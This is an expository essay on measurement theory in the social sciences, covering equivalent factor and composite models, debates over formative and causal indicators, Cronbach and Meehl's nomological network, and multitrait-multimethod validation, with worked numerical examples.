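Kruasom calls models like these empirically equivalent. The predictions of near-equivalent models differ so little that researchers can't tell the models apart with a sample of ordinary size. If one fits slightly better, that may be only because it has more adjustable parameters.

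Failing the test isn't conclusive either, because imperfect effect indicators can depart from the expected pattern, as Edwards and Bagozzi point out. Still, a clear failure shows that at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong, while a pass doesn't rule out any of the equivalent models.

### What a wrong choice costs

Simulations suggest that picking the most familiar of several models that fit equally well can distort the results. MacKenzie, Podsakoff and Jarvis (2005) generated data with known effects between constructs, some of which were determined by their indicators. They then fitted models in which those constructs determined the indicators instead. This mistake inflated the estimated effects between constructs by as much as 400% when the misspecified construct was the predictor, and shrank them by as much as 80% when it was the outcome.

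Those percentages are for unstandardised effects, which depend on the construct's units. A factor contains only what its indicators share, so it often varies less than a composite of the same indicators. When it does, a one-unit difference in the factor is larger relative to the variation between people. This change of units may explain some of the inflation.

Standardised effects can be badly wrong too. In *Worse Than Measurement Error*, Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2020) found that fitting a common factor to data that no common factor produced can severely bias the estimated relations between constructs, even when the model fits perfectly.

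A model can fit the data perfectly and still produce a very inaccurate estimate. Suppose a person's stress load is the sum of four standardised components, such as money trouble and illness. Each pair of components correlates at 0.10, and each component correlates with poor sleep at 0.30. The stress load then correlates with poor sleep at 0.53. A one-factor model gives every component a loading of √0.10, or about 0.32, and estimates the factor's correlation with poor sleep as 0.30 / √0.10, or about 0.95. The model reproduces every correlation in the data exactly, but its estimate is far above the true 0.53.

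The error arises because the factor model treats whatever is peculiar to money trouble or illness as measurement error, and then corrects the correlation upwards to allow for it. But in a composite, the peculiar part of each component belongs to the construct. For k equally weighted components that all correlate at r, and that relate equally to the outcome, the factor model multiplies the true correlation by

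√[(1 + (k − 1)r) / (kr)]

With four components, this is 1.80 when r is 0.10 and 1.12 when r is 0.50. The mistake is therefore largest when the components are weakly correlated, which is also when a common cause is least plausible.

Rhemtulla and colleagues checked that such results didn't depend on the particular numbers chosen. They generated 20,000 sets of correlations in which an outside variable affected four components, the components made up a composite, and the composite affected an outcome. The outside variable's effect on the composite and the composite's effect on the outcome were both 0.6, but the outside variable affected some components more than others. The composite model recovered the true effects, and the factor model generally did not. When the analysis included the outcome but left out the outside variable, the factor model always fitted perfectly, so checking its fit could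 not have revealed the error.

Using a composite for everything would also cause errors. If people report the four components of stress with a reliability of 0.8 (80% of the variance in each report is real), the correlation between the sum and poor sleep falls from 0.53 to 0.48. A plain sum also understates correlations when there is a common cause. With the loadings from the start of this section, a true correlation of 0.50 between the construct and an outcome would appear as 0.43. These errors are much smaller than the one in the stress example, but they mean a composite isn't automatically the cautious choice.

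### Evidence that fit cannot supply

Equivalent models predict the same correlations, so researchers need other evidence to choose between them. Kruasom suggests evidence such as experiments, the order of events, and relations with outside variables.

Although order in time is the simplest of these to understand, it is often the hardest to establish. Edwards and Bagozzi describe studies in which giving people a switch that stopped an electric shock increased their sense of control. If researchers ask about control only afterwards, the change in the construct comes before the answers, as it should for effect indicators. This argument assumes that the switch changed how much control people felt, not just what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

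Surveys taken at a single time give only weak evidence of the order in which health problems arise. In the EQ-5D data, 3,031 people reported pain or anxiety but no trouble with mobility, self-care or usual activities, and only 94 reported the reverse. Gamst-Klaussen and colleagues take this to suggest that symptoms come first, but slight pain may just be much more common than difficulty walking or washing. Following the same people over several years would give better evidence.

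An experiment can distinguish the two models even though they predict identical correlations, because it changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. Suppose an employer chooses half its staff at random and reduces their workload. If pressure at work causes anxiety, their nervousness, worrying and trouble relaxing should all fall, in the ratio 0.8 : 0.7 : 0.6. If pressure is only an effect of anxiety, they should report less pressure, but the other three should not change.

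VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2022), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, turned this idea into a general test. They distinguish a model that merely describes the correlations among the indicators from a *structural* one, in which outside variables relate to the indicators only through the latent variable. If the structural model is true, a treatment must change the indicators in proportion to their loadings. For a treatment T and any two indicators i and j,

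(effect of T on yᵢ) / λᵢ = (effect of T on yⱼ) / λⱼ

A treatment that raised η by half a standard deviation would raise our four original answers by 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25. If it raised only the first, by 0.40, the structural model would be false, even if every tetrad vanished.

The same rule applies to outcomes, even without an experiment. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt tested it on the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a questionnaire that researchers often treat as measuring one thing. If a single latent variable accounted for any link with mortality, the difference between the earlier answers of people who later died and those who survived, divided by the item's loading, should have been the same for every item. The data provided strong evidence that it varied between items. The test would still be valid if age or illness affected both satisfaction and survival, because under the structural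 model they can be related to the answers only through the latent variable.

This result doesn't show which model is right, since there may be several latent variables, or none, or the items may have effects of their own. A composite can also pass this test. In the stress example, all four components have the same loading and the same correlation with poor sleep, so the proportions are exactly what the structural model requires. Researchers therefore need to try several outside variables, preferably ones they expect to affect the components differently. A pay rise, for instance, should reduce money trouble more than illness.

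Researchers can also test the model with new indicators if they predict in advance how those indicators should behave. Suppose a new question correlates with the first of our answers at 0.48. If it is a further effect of the same construct, its loading must be 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, and it should correlate with the other answers at 0.42, 0.36 and 0.30. Only these last three correlations test the model, because the first was used to calculate the loading.

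But a new question much like the old ones may pass for the wrong reason. *Should researchers use single indicators, best indicators, or multiple indicators* warns that extra indicators can entrench a latent variable without making it a better one, because similar items may fit together well and still miss the variable whose causes and effects the researcher's theory describes. A new indicator is more informative if the rival explanations predict different results for it. If the answers about anxiety correlate only because the questions have similar wording, they should not correlate with a colleague's count of how often the person paces before meetings. If anxiety causes both the answers and the pacing, the count should correlate with all the answers, and most strongly with those that have the highest loadings.

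## Whether indicators that form a construct measure anything

Most methodologists who have written on the question doubt that causal indicators, or the components of a composite, measure anything. *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* cites ten works that reject formative measurement and names one exception, *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators: A Minority Report* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017). The critics mostly have causal indicators in mind. Several of their arguments don't apply to composites, but composites have a different problem.

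### A construct that needs outcomes

Suppose that socioeconomic status (SES) means a person's social standing, and that education and income are two of its causes:

SES = γ₁ × education + γ₂ × income + ζ

Data on education and income give only the variance of each and their covariance. These three numbers would be the same whether γ₁ and γ₂ were 2 and 3 or 5 and −1. A model is *unidentified* when the data can't determine its coefficients, and adding more people or more causes wouldn't solve the problem here. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015), in *Calling Models With Causal Indicators “Measurement Models” Implies More Than They Can Deliver*, point out that even population data on every causal indicator could be combined in infinitely many ways, each giving a different latent variable. Effect indicators don't have this problem, because three of them are enough to determine their loadings.

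To identify the SES model, researchers have to add at least two things that SES affects:

education, income → SES → museum visits, books read

If SES affects museum visits by β₁, education affects them by γ₁β₁ and income by γ₂β₁. Researchers can then estimate γ₁ and γ₂ as in the MIMIC model, by setting β₁ to 1 and treating the two outcomes as effect indicators.

Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, objects that a theory may not include any outcomes of the construct. In a study of whether stress harms health, health is the theory's final outcome, but a model in which symptoms determine health also needs something that health affects. One reply is that researchers can ask people how healthy they are in general, and Edwards grants that suitable effect indicators usually exist.

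But this reply weakens the case that causal indicators measure the latent variable. Rhemtulla and colleagues argue that once a model has the right effect indicators, it doesn't need the causal indicators to identify the latent variable. The causal indicators may still be worth studying as causes. On this view, a hospital stay helps explain why a woman feels unhealthy, and her ratings of her own health measure how unhealthy she feels.

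Defenders of causal indicators can answer that this definition of measurement is too narrow. Bainter and Bollen, whose article Rhemtulla and colleagues were answering, count variables as measures of a concept if they share "conceptual unity" and correspond to its meaning. Even if we use the word that way, we still can't determine someone's level of perceived health from a list of her hospital stays when γ is unknown and ζ is unobserved.

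### When the outcomes set the weights

The choice of outcomes would matter less if every pair gave the same γ₁ and γ₂. Here are some hypothetical effects of education and income, each estimated with the other held fixed.

| Outcome | Effect of education | Effect of income |
|---|---|---|
| Museum visits | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Books read | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Price of car | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Spending on holidays | 0.08 | 0.32 |

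Two researchers each use education and income as indicators of a construct they call "SES". The first uses museum visits and books as outcomes and gets a model that fits perfectly, with education counting four times as much as income. The second uses cars and holidays and also gets a perfect fit, but with income counting four times as much as education. Ann is one standard deviation above average in education and one below in income, and Ben is the opposite. Leaving ζ aside, Ann's SES is 0.30 and Ben's is −0.30 in the first study, and the scores are reversed in the second.

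This is *interpretational confounding*, in which the estimates give a construct a different meaning from the one the researcher intended. Edwards quotes the sociologist David Heise, who saw the problem in 1972. Heise wrote that a construct formed this way is "the composite that best predicts the dependent variable", so it depends as much on the outcome as on the indicators.

Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007), in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, made this a central objection to formative measurement. They also doubted that a formative construct can act as a "point variable", roughly a single point through which the indicators' effects on other variables pass. They advised researchers to choose effect indicators whenever possible.

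If a construct is a single point, its indicators must affect every outcome in the same ratio. Education's effect on outcome j is γ₁βⱼ and income's is γ₂βⱼ, so their ratio is γ₁/γ₂ for every outcome. A single model of all four outcomes in the table fails because this ratio would have to be both 4 and ¼.

In *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators*, Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008) used real data on 331 films to model a construct, the attractiveness of a film's personnel, with the "power" of its stars, director and producer as causal indicators. They estimated the indicators' standardised weights four times, using a different pair of outcomes each time.

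| Outcomes | Stars | Director | Producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema screens in weeks 1 and 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10* |
| Critics' and viewers' ratings | −0.05* | 0.11 | −0.04* |
| Short-term and long-term box office | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| VHS and DVD rentals | −0.01* | 0.15 | 0.31 |

(Weights with an asterisk were not significantly different from zero at the 5% level.)

Star power helped most in getting a film onto screens and had no detectable effect on how people rated it. The first three models fitted well, but the rentals model did not, because star power helped DVD rentals and not VHS rentals. A single model of all eight outcomes had a chi-square statistic of 1,351.5 on 41 degrees of freedom, whereas a correct model would have one near 41.

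The first three models fit well, but the two outcomes in each pair correlated at 0.83 or more. They were close to being the same thing measured twice, so anything that affected one would affect the other in much the same way. As Franke and colleagues say, the ratio rule cannot test whether the indicators form a construct when the outcomes are this similar.

### Bollen's reply

Bollen replied to Howell and colleagues that the problem comes from misspecified models, not from causal indicators. If education and income affected all four outcomes only through social standing, the ratio would be the same for every outcome, and the two researchers would agree about Ann and Ben. They disagree because at least one of their models is false. A later simulation by Bainter and Bollen supports this, since the coefficients of causal indicators stayed stable across correctly specified models. Rhemtulla and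 colleagues accept that result.

Howell, Breivik and Wilcox answered in *Is Formative Measurement Really Measurement?* that researchers typically cannot detect this kind of misspecification in practice, and so cannot distinguish it from interpretational confounding. The researcher with only museum visits and books is in this position, because her model fits perfectly and she has no sign that it is wrong.

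"Typically" may be too strong, because a lot depends on how much the outcomes differ. Franke and colleagues also examined corporate citizenship. The three indicators were how far firms met their legal, economic and philanthropic responsibilities, and the three outcomes were customer loyalty, business performance and employee commitment. The correlations among the outcomes averaged only 0.26. The model fit well by one common measure, and all three weights were significant, but the software's diagnostics suggested that the indicators' effects on the outcomes were not proportional. When Franke and colleagues let economic citizenship affect the outcomes directly, chi-square fell from 15.62 on 6 degrees of freedom to 3.36 on 4. Economic citizenship had its largest effect on business performance, whereas the construct formed by the other two indicators had by far its largest effect on employee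 commitment.

So Bollen seems right about the source of the problem, and Howell and colleagues are right that a single well-fitting model is poor protection against it. Bollen (2011) himself says that assessing validity depends on adequate fit and on estimates that stay fairly stable from one model to another, a test the film construct would not pass.

Researchers can also easily misspecify a model by accident. Rhemtulla and colleagues imagine a researcher who records the time people spend with friends, family, coworkers and online contacts, and wants to know whether social interaction improves their friendships and their well-being. To identify the model, she has to assume that friendship quality and well-being are unrelated among people with the same level of social interaction. If good friendships themselves make people happier, that link becomes part of the variable she has labelled "social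 interaction". The model has used the two outcomes she wanted to explain as effect indicators of that variable.

### Edwards's other objections

Edwards treated formative measurement as potentially viable in his 2000 article with Bagozzi. By 2011 he argued that researchers should abandon it, for six reasons, one of which was identification.

*Dimensionality.* Survey designers avoid asking for a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness, because nobody can tell what a middling answer refers to. Edwards argues that adding up three separate ratings reintroduces this ambiguity. Knowing the weights isn't enough to interpret the total. If three uncorrelated ratings have equal weights but variances of 9, 1 and 1, the first accounts for 82% (9/11) of the variance in their sum. This ambiguity is a good reason to check the variances and report the separate ratings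 alongside the total. It is a weaker reason to avoid totals, because a researcher who has kept the three ratings can still consult them, whereas a single combined question never collects them.

Edwards argues that internal consistency, whether high or low, cannot show whether a construct causes its indicators or the indicators cause the construct. Bollen would agree, and the point is a criticism of careless use of causal indicators more than of the indicators themselves.

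On measurement error, Edwards repeats the complaint he made with Bagozzi that the causal-indicator equation assumes the recorded values contain no error, and adds that errors in them bias γ. His remedy is still to draw the causal arrows from true income and education instead of the recorded values, ideally with several questions about each. With only one question about income, the researcher has to assume a value for its reliability. This repairs the model without refuting it, since the model still treats income as a cause of SES.

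Some researchers judge the validity of causal indicators by the size of γ, or by how little of the construct's variance is left to ζ. Both depend on which outcomes the model includes. In the film data, the same three indicators explained 2% of the variance in personnel attractiveness when the outcomes were ratings and 11% when they were rentals. Changing the outcomes is unlikely to have made the indicators more valid.

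Edwards is right that the indicators of a composite don't cause it, because a part can't cause the whole it belongs to. If SES is defined as a combination of education and income, graduating doesn't cause a rise in SES in the way that it might cause a rise in pay. His argument is less convincing for causal indicators. He says that ζ adds nothing to the construct's meaning because it stands for unknown aspects of the construct. But the meaning comes from a definition, such as stress as strain, that doesn't list any causes.

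Edwards's alternative to formative measurement is closer to Bollen's position than his title suggests. To study overall job satisfaction, he would ask people general questions, such as whether they agree that "In general, I am satisfied with my job". He would separately measure their satisfaction with pay, coworkers and so on, and estimate how much each contributes to overall satisfaction. This is a MIMIC model with better measurement of the causes. Overall satisfaction is measured by the general questions, as Rhemtulla and colleagues say it must be.

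He suggests that the same approach might work for SES, by asking people how high they are on the social ladder. Antonoplis gives reasons to doubt this. In one unpublished study, people who placed themselves on such a ladder considered their spirituality, ethical values and health as well as money and schooling. Black Americans, on average, place themselves higher than White Americans do, despite lower scores on education, employment and income. The ladder may be a good measure of where people think they stand, but a researcher who wants to measure their actual standing needs some other effect of that standing.

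### Whether a formed variable is real

Lee, Cadogan and Chamberlain make the more sweeping claim that formative variables are not real. If they are right, asking whether the indicators measure the variable is pointless, because there is nothing to measure.

Bollen and Diamantopoulos reply that constructs exist independently of their measures, and that theory determines whether a given indicator is a cause or an effect of the construct. On this view, "formative" describes how an indicator relates to a construct, not a type of construct. The same construct can have both cause and effect indicators, as perceived health did.

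A room's temperature illustrates the reply. Sunshine and the heater both raise it. A notebook that records hours of sun and heater settings contains causal indicators of something real, so Lee and colleagues' claim can't hold for causal indicators in general. But the notebook alone doesn't measure the temperature, because it doesn't show how many degrees an hour of sun adds in this room, and it omits other causes, such as the draught under the door. A thermometer reading is an effect of the temperature, and anyone with a good thermometer can find out how warm the room is without the notebook. Bollen and Diamantopoulos can therefore be right that a construct with causal indicators may be real, even if their critics are right that those indicators don't measure it.

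Bollen and Diamantopoulos argue that effect indicators are also open to interpretational confounding. They are right, since adding a badly chosen outcome to a model can shift the loadings of any latent variable. But with four effect indicators, a researcher can estimate the loadings and test the model before she adds any outcome, so she will notice if the loadings change afterwards. She can't do this with causal indicators alone, because she has no earlier estimates to compare.

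Lee and colleagues' claim is more plausible for composites, although "not real" is an odd way to put it. The sum of a family's two incomes is as real as the incomes themselves, but there is no separate quantity that the sum could mismeasure.

### Composites that behave as units

Rhemtulla and colleagues note that a composite with fixed weights is safe from interpretational confounding, because no outcome can alter the weights. They add that nobody would claim that the components "measure" the composite. Composites can be defended without that claim. Jörg Henseler and Florian Schuberth are among the methodologists who regard them as a respectable way to represent a construct in their own right, and have in mind things that people design or assemble from parts. Henseler's chapter *Model Specification* treats the composite model as an alternative to the model with effect indicators. Kruasom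 uses the term *emergent variable* for a construct that its components make up and that may acquire a meaning of its own at a higher level of organisation. A company's digital capability might be one, if its parts together achieve something that none would alone.

This is more than a choice of words, because it can be wrong. If a composite behaves as a unit, its components affect other things only through the total. Suppose that c = 2x₁ + 3x₂ and that an outcome depends on c alone:

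y = βc + error = 2βx₁ + 3βx₂ + error

If the composite acts as a unit, regressing y or any other outcome on its two components should give coefficients in the ratio 2:3. Franke and colleagues applied the same rule to causal indicators, though here there is no disturbance term ζ. Data can therefore count against the claim that a composite acts as a unit, but not against its definition.

The claim holds up well for alcohol. The beer, wine and spirits a person drinks can be added into a total, with each drink weighted by its alcohol content. The type of drink the alcohol came from should make little difference to drunkenness, so the three drinks affect slurred speech and poor balance in nearly the same ratio. Other outcomes need other composites. Franke and colleagues say that fullness may depend on the calories or liquid in the drinks, and hangovers on whether the drinks were light or dark.

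### What a composite can cause

It is harder to say whether a composite can cause anything that its components don't. Suppose a price index gives food a weight of 0.2, rent 0.3 and everything else 0.5. The index rises by 3% if either food prices rise by 15% or rents rise by 10%, but the two increases hurt different people. A homeowner will hardly notice the rent increase, so a 3% rise in the index has no single effect on her spending.

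But suppose the law ties pensions to the index. Then pensions rise by 3% in both cases, whichever prices went up. Strictly, the cause is the figure that the statistics office publishes, together with the law that requires officials to act on it. The index acts as a unit here because an institution treats it as one. If a clerk entered a price wrongly, pensions would follow the mistaken figure even though no price in the shops had changed.

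SES defined as the sum of education and income, each in standard units, behaves like the index in the first of these cases. With the imaginary effects from earlier, someone who gains a point of SES through education makes 0.40 more museum visits, and someone who gains it through income makes 0.10 more. A researcher who reports "the effect of SES" is reporting an average of the two, with weights that depend on how people in the sample differed. Antonoplis recommends speaking of the effect of income or the effect of education, and keeping "SES" as a reminder of which conditions to consider. Edwards likewise recommends removing a construct from the model if it is only a combination of its measures, and studying the components together.

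That advice is good for explaining votes or museum visits, but it is less helpful to a ministry that has to divide a budget among schools and needs one number for each. The ministry's formula can be exactly defined and useful, and it can even affect how much money a school receives. None of this is evidence that families have a social standing beyond their income and schooling, because the formula would give every family a score either way. Kruasom makes the general point that a weighting rule can define a score without establishing what the score means.

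Good statistical fit would not supply the missing evidence either. Stenner, Stone and Burdick argue in *Indexing vs. Measuring* that only an experimental test of a substantive theory can clearly separate a latent variable from an index. To test for social standing, a researcher might send landlords, banks and clubs applications that differ only in whether the applicant has a famous surname. If all three favored the famous name by amounts that a theory of social standing had predicted, that would be some evidence for an attribute that the ministry's formula leaves out.

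## Building and testing a nomological network

A theory that predicts how landlords, banks and clubs will treat someone with a famous surname connects social standing to things people can observe. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) made such connections the basis for judging what a test measures. Both had served on an American Psychological Association committee that tried to decide what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. They thought the usual kind of evidence couldn't establish what many tests measure.

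### Validity as correlation with a criterion

The usual evidence was a correlation between the test and a *criterion*, an independent measure of what the tester wanted to predict. An employer might ask applicants to arrange blocks, and later correlate their scores with how well they did the job. He cares only about job performance, so if the correlation is high he can use the test without having to ask what it measures.

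Checking a test against a criterion doesn't work when the criterion is no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who suspects that people who count the dots in a printed figure are compulsively rigid, and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter may be no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots. Any better criterion used to check the psychiatrist would need checking too.

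A test can also correlate with an attribute it doesn't measure. Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, cites a remark by the psychologist J. P. Guilford that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. By that standard, a bathroom scale would be a valid test of height, because height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population. A correlation depends on who or what is in the sample. If a perfect metre stick is used on a set of rods of equal length, every reading is correct, but the readings can't correlate with length because the length doesn't vary.

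### Six principles

Cronbach and Meehl proposed asking which constructs account for the differences in people's scores. The first of their six principles is that explaining scientifically what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. Together, these laws form the nomological network (*nomos* is Greek for "law").

The second principle lists the kinds of law, which may be no more than statistical tendencies. For anxiety proneness, they might be:

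- between observations: people whose palms sweat when they fail in one subject also sweat when they fail in another;
- between a construct and observations: people prone to anxiety sweat more under threat;
- between constructs: people prone to anxiety tend to lack self-confidence.

Under the remaining principles, at least some of the network's laws must involve observations, though a construct may be many steps away from them. Researchers learn more about a construct by adding laws or making the existing ones more precise. They may add a construct or a law if it leads to predictions that observations confirm, or if it lets fewer laws predict the same observations. When the observations don't fit, researchers have some freedom to choose which part of the network to change.

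Under the last principle, two different procedures measure the same thing when the network ties both to the same construct. Physicists can't put a thermometer in the sun, but they treat its temperature and the temperature of a gas in a laboratory as the same property because their theory connects the two.

A claim about a test can be combined with other propositions in the network to predict a correlation. Suppose a researcher claims that 64% of the variance in a new questionnaire's scores comes from anxiety proneness, so that the two correlate at 0.8, and anxiety proneness is already known to correlate at 0.6 with sweating under threat. If nothing else connects the questionnaire to sweating, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

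### Test X and anxiety

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. A researcher who only wants to predict sweating doesn't have to interpret the correlation, but she does if she claims that X measures anxiety proneness. Perhaps the students who sweat are the ambitious ones, and X measures academic aspiration instead.

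Further studies of X give these correlations:

| Other variable | Correlation with X |
|---|---|
| Fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness | 0.45 |
| Loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shock | 0.55 |
| The Taylor anxiety scale | 0.68 |
| Social class, vocational aim and value-orientation | Negligible |

X also separates diagnosed groups. Patients with an anxiety state have the highest average score, followed in order by those with reactive depression, people classed as normal, and those with a psychopathic personality. Sweating over psychology correlates at 0.60 with sweating over mathematics, so the reaction isn't specific to one exam.

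The negligible correlations matter as much as the high ones. If X measured academic aspiration, it should correlate with the careers people want and with what they value. The high correlations also count against this interpretation, since ambition wouldn't obviously explain why electric shocks disrupt the thinking of people who score high on X.

Ruling out aspiration leaves other rival explanations, such as general unhappiness. Unhappy people might well look tense and score high on an anxiety scale. The order of the groups gives some evidence against this explanation, because depressed patients would probably score highest on a test of unhappiness. But a researcher can look for such evidence only after thinking of the rival explanation.

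Successful predictions are stronger evidence when they concern very different behaviour. The Pd scale in the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, came from research on hospital patients diagnosed as psychopathic. Cronbach and Meehl list other groups with high scores, including hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and pupils whose classmates thought them irresponsible. They challenge the reader to define a criterion that covers both the hunters and the actors. They explain the scores with a rough theory of the psychopathic personality, and say that any clinician who knew the questionnaire could have guessed all these results from that theory. Such guesses are more convincing when made before seeing the data, but the paper mentions asking experts to predict the result only for the hunters.

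### How a test can overtake its criterion

A criterion can be good enough to start research and still turn out to be a worse measure than the test it was used to check. People first knew about temperature because some objects felt hotter than others, so they would accept a column of mercury as a measure only if it roughly agreed with touch. But observers agreed well on the mercury's height, and they used it to find regularities they had not found by touch. For example, samples of the same material melted at almost the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose almost linearly with the mercury's height. Kinetic theory then explained why heat makes mercury expand. Disagreement with touch is no longer a reason to reject a thermometer.

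Cronbach and Meehl thought that trust in intelligence tests had developed in the same way as trust in thermometers. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's scale because it tended to agree with teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists would trust the score and ask whether his personality or study habits explained the complaints. The parallel is incomplete because the paper offers no theory of intelligence that corresponds to kinetic theory. A psychologist who trusts the test over the teachers therefore has less support than a physicist who trusts the thermometer.

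### Procedures for testing the network

Researchers can test a nomological network in many ways. For each test, the theory determines which result would count as support, so a high correlation isn't always good.

Comparing groups is one of the simplest methods. Thurstone and Chave showed that church members and people who didn't go to church scored differently on a scale of attitudes to the church. No difference would have been a serious problem for the scale. A perfect separation would also have been suspicious, because some people presumably attend without enthusiasm. Children should find intelligence items easier as they get older, but an item that correlates at 0.95 with age among primary-school children measures little besides age.

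Two tests meant to measure the same construct should usually correlate. Within one test, items about dominance should correlate if dominance is a general tendency. But items can also correlate for reasons unrelated to the construct. On one test of interpreting data, scores depended heavily on whether people preferred to answer "probably true" or "certainly true", whatever the question.

Intervening is more informative than waiting to see whether scores change. If coaching raises pupils' test scores and also improves their schoolwork, the test may well measure intellectual functioning. If it raises only the scores, that counts against the test. Researchers can also ask some people to answer truthfully and others to answer as if they were trying to impress an employer. A large difference between the two groups' scores limits how far the scores can reflect people's typical behaviour.

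Finally, researchers can watch how people arrive at their answers. A low score on a mathematics test means something different if the pupil misread the questions. One study of a Navy aptitude test found that it drew on two abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

### When a prediction fails

Suppose the questionnaire correlates with sweating at 0.10 instead of the predicted 0.48. Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations. The questionnaire may not measure anxiety proneness, the theory that anxious people sweat more may be wrong, or the experiment may have been faulty, perhaps because the threat frightened nobody.

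The failed prediction can't show which of these is right, so researchers have to consider how well the theory and the questionnaire have each done in other tests. They should give up the claim about the questionnaire if the theory has passed many varied tests, and revise the theory if the questionnaire has the better record. According to the paper, most of psychology falls somewhere in between.

This freedom is easy to abuse, because a researcher who likes her test can always blame the theory. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require new data for any revised theory or rescored test, normally before publication. They are stricter with people who use tests to make decisions about others. They say these users should stop relying on a test when a sound study produces negative evidence, until someone resolves the conflict.

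Elsewhere in the paper they write that a single sound finding contrary to expectation can overturn a whole theoretical structure. This is compatible with letting researchers choose what to revise, because one failed prediction shows that the theory, the claim about the test and the assumptions about the experiment can't all be true, but not which of them is false.

### How much of the score is the construct

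Cronbach and Meehl treat a test's degree of validity as the proportion of the variance in its scores that the construct accounts for. Researchers can rarely calculate this proportion exactly, because they have no perfect measure of the construct to compare with the test, but they can sometimes find upper and lower bounds.

If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, a creativity test shouldn't correlate with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If the two correlate at 0.40, they share 16% of their variance (0.40 squared), so at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance (the part that isn't random error) is irrelevant to creativity.

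For the lower bound, they use a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity and correlates at 0.60 with the test. If creativity is all that the two share, their correlation is the product of their loadings:

c × l = 0.60

where c is the test's loading on creativity and l is the laboratory problem's. Since l can't be more than 1, c must be at least 0.60, and c² at least 0.36. Creativity therefore accounts for between 36% and 84% of the variance.

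Cronbach and Meehl call the lower bound tentative because the test and the problem may share something besides creativity. If performance on both also depends on persistence, for example, creativity might contribute 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the correlation and persistence the other 0.35. Creativity would then account for only 25% of the variance in the test, which is below the supposed minimum.

### Several attributes and several methods

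Two measures may also correlate because they use the same method. For example, some people agree with almost any statement, which raises the correlation between questionnaires on different subjects. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring at least two attributes, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table.

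One of their examples comes from a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another and took a word-association test. Here are the results for courtesy and honesty. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how closely two measurements of the same thing by the same method agree.

| | Courtesy, peers | Honesty, peers | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
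| Courtesy, peers | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, peers | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

Campbell and Fiske first require that different methods of measuring the same attribute agree, which they call *convergent validity*. The two measures of courtesy correlate at only 0.13, and the two of honesty at 0.12. The word test's low reliability only partly explains this. If both courtesy measures captured the same attribute, their reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.28 would still allow a correlation of √(0.82 × 0.28), or about 0.48.

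Their other requirements concern *discriminant validity*, whether measures of different attributes can be told apart. The two measures of courtesy should correlate more highly with each other than either does with a measure of honesty by the other method, but courtesy on the word test correlates slightly more highly with peer-rated honesty (0.14) than with peer-rated courtesy. The two courtesy measures should also correlate more highly with each other than courtesy and honesty do when measured by the same method. But the peer ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate at 0.74, almost as high as the reliabilities, so the children barely distinguished a courteous classmate from an honest one. The last requirement is that the attributes show the same pattern of correlations whatever the method, which takes at least three attributes to check.

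A test can therefore fail because it correlates too highly with a test of something else. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a test of social intelligence alongside one of "mental alertness". Three parts of the social intelligence test correlated on average 0.28 with one another and 0.36 with three parts of the alertness test. These data gave no reason to think that the social questions measured a separate ability.

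### Putting a number on validity

In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack (2021) argues that psychologists adopted the term "construct validity" but not the advice to work out how much of it a test has. Articles often state that a measure is valid, as if validity were all or nothing, and many offer only its reliability as evidence. He takes the limited multi-method research to suggest that about 30% to 50% of the variance in rating scales is valid. He says nobody has quantified the validity of the most widely used self-esteem measure, a ten-item scale from 1965.

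The calculation needs at least three methods, because the correlation between two gives only the product of their loadings. If people's self-ratings correlate at 0.4 with a friend's ratings of them, both loadings could be about 0.63, making 40% of the variance in each set of ratings valid. But the loadings could also be 0.8 and 0.5, making the valid shares 64% and 25%.

Three raters are enough if the attribute is the only thing that connects their ratings. In a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that Schimmack co-wrote, parents and teachers rated how well children listened. Mothers' ratings correlated with fathers' at 0.558 and with teachers' at 0.450, and fathers' correlated with teachers' at 0.436. Each correlation is the product of two loadings, so the square of the mothers' loading is

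0.558 × 0.450 / 0.436 = 0.58

The same method gives 54% for fathers and 35% for teachers. The parents' figures may be too high, because mothers and fathers talk to each other about their children.

A more serious problem with calling these percentages the validity of the ratings as measures of listening is that the raters, who also judged how organised the children were, seem to have barely distinguished the two qualities. Ratings by different people correlated at 0.42 on average when they were about the same quality, and at 0.40 when one was about listening and the other about being organised. In a full statistical model, the two underlying factors correlated at 0.99. So the 58% measures how well mothers detected whatever the raters agreed about, which was apparently not listening in particular.

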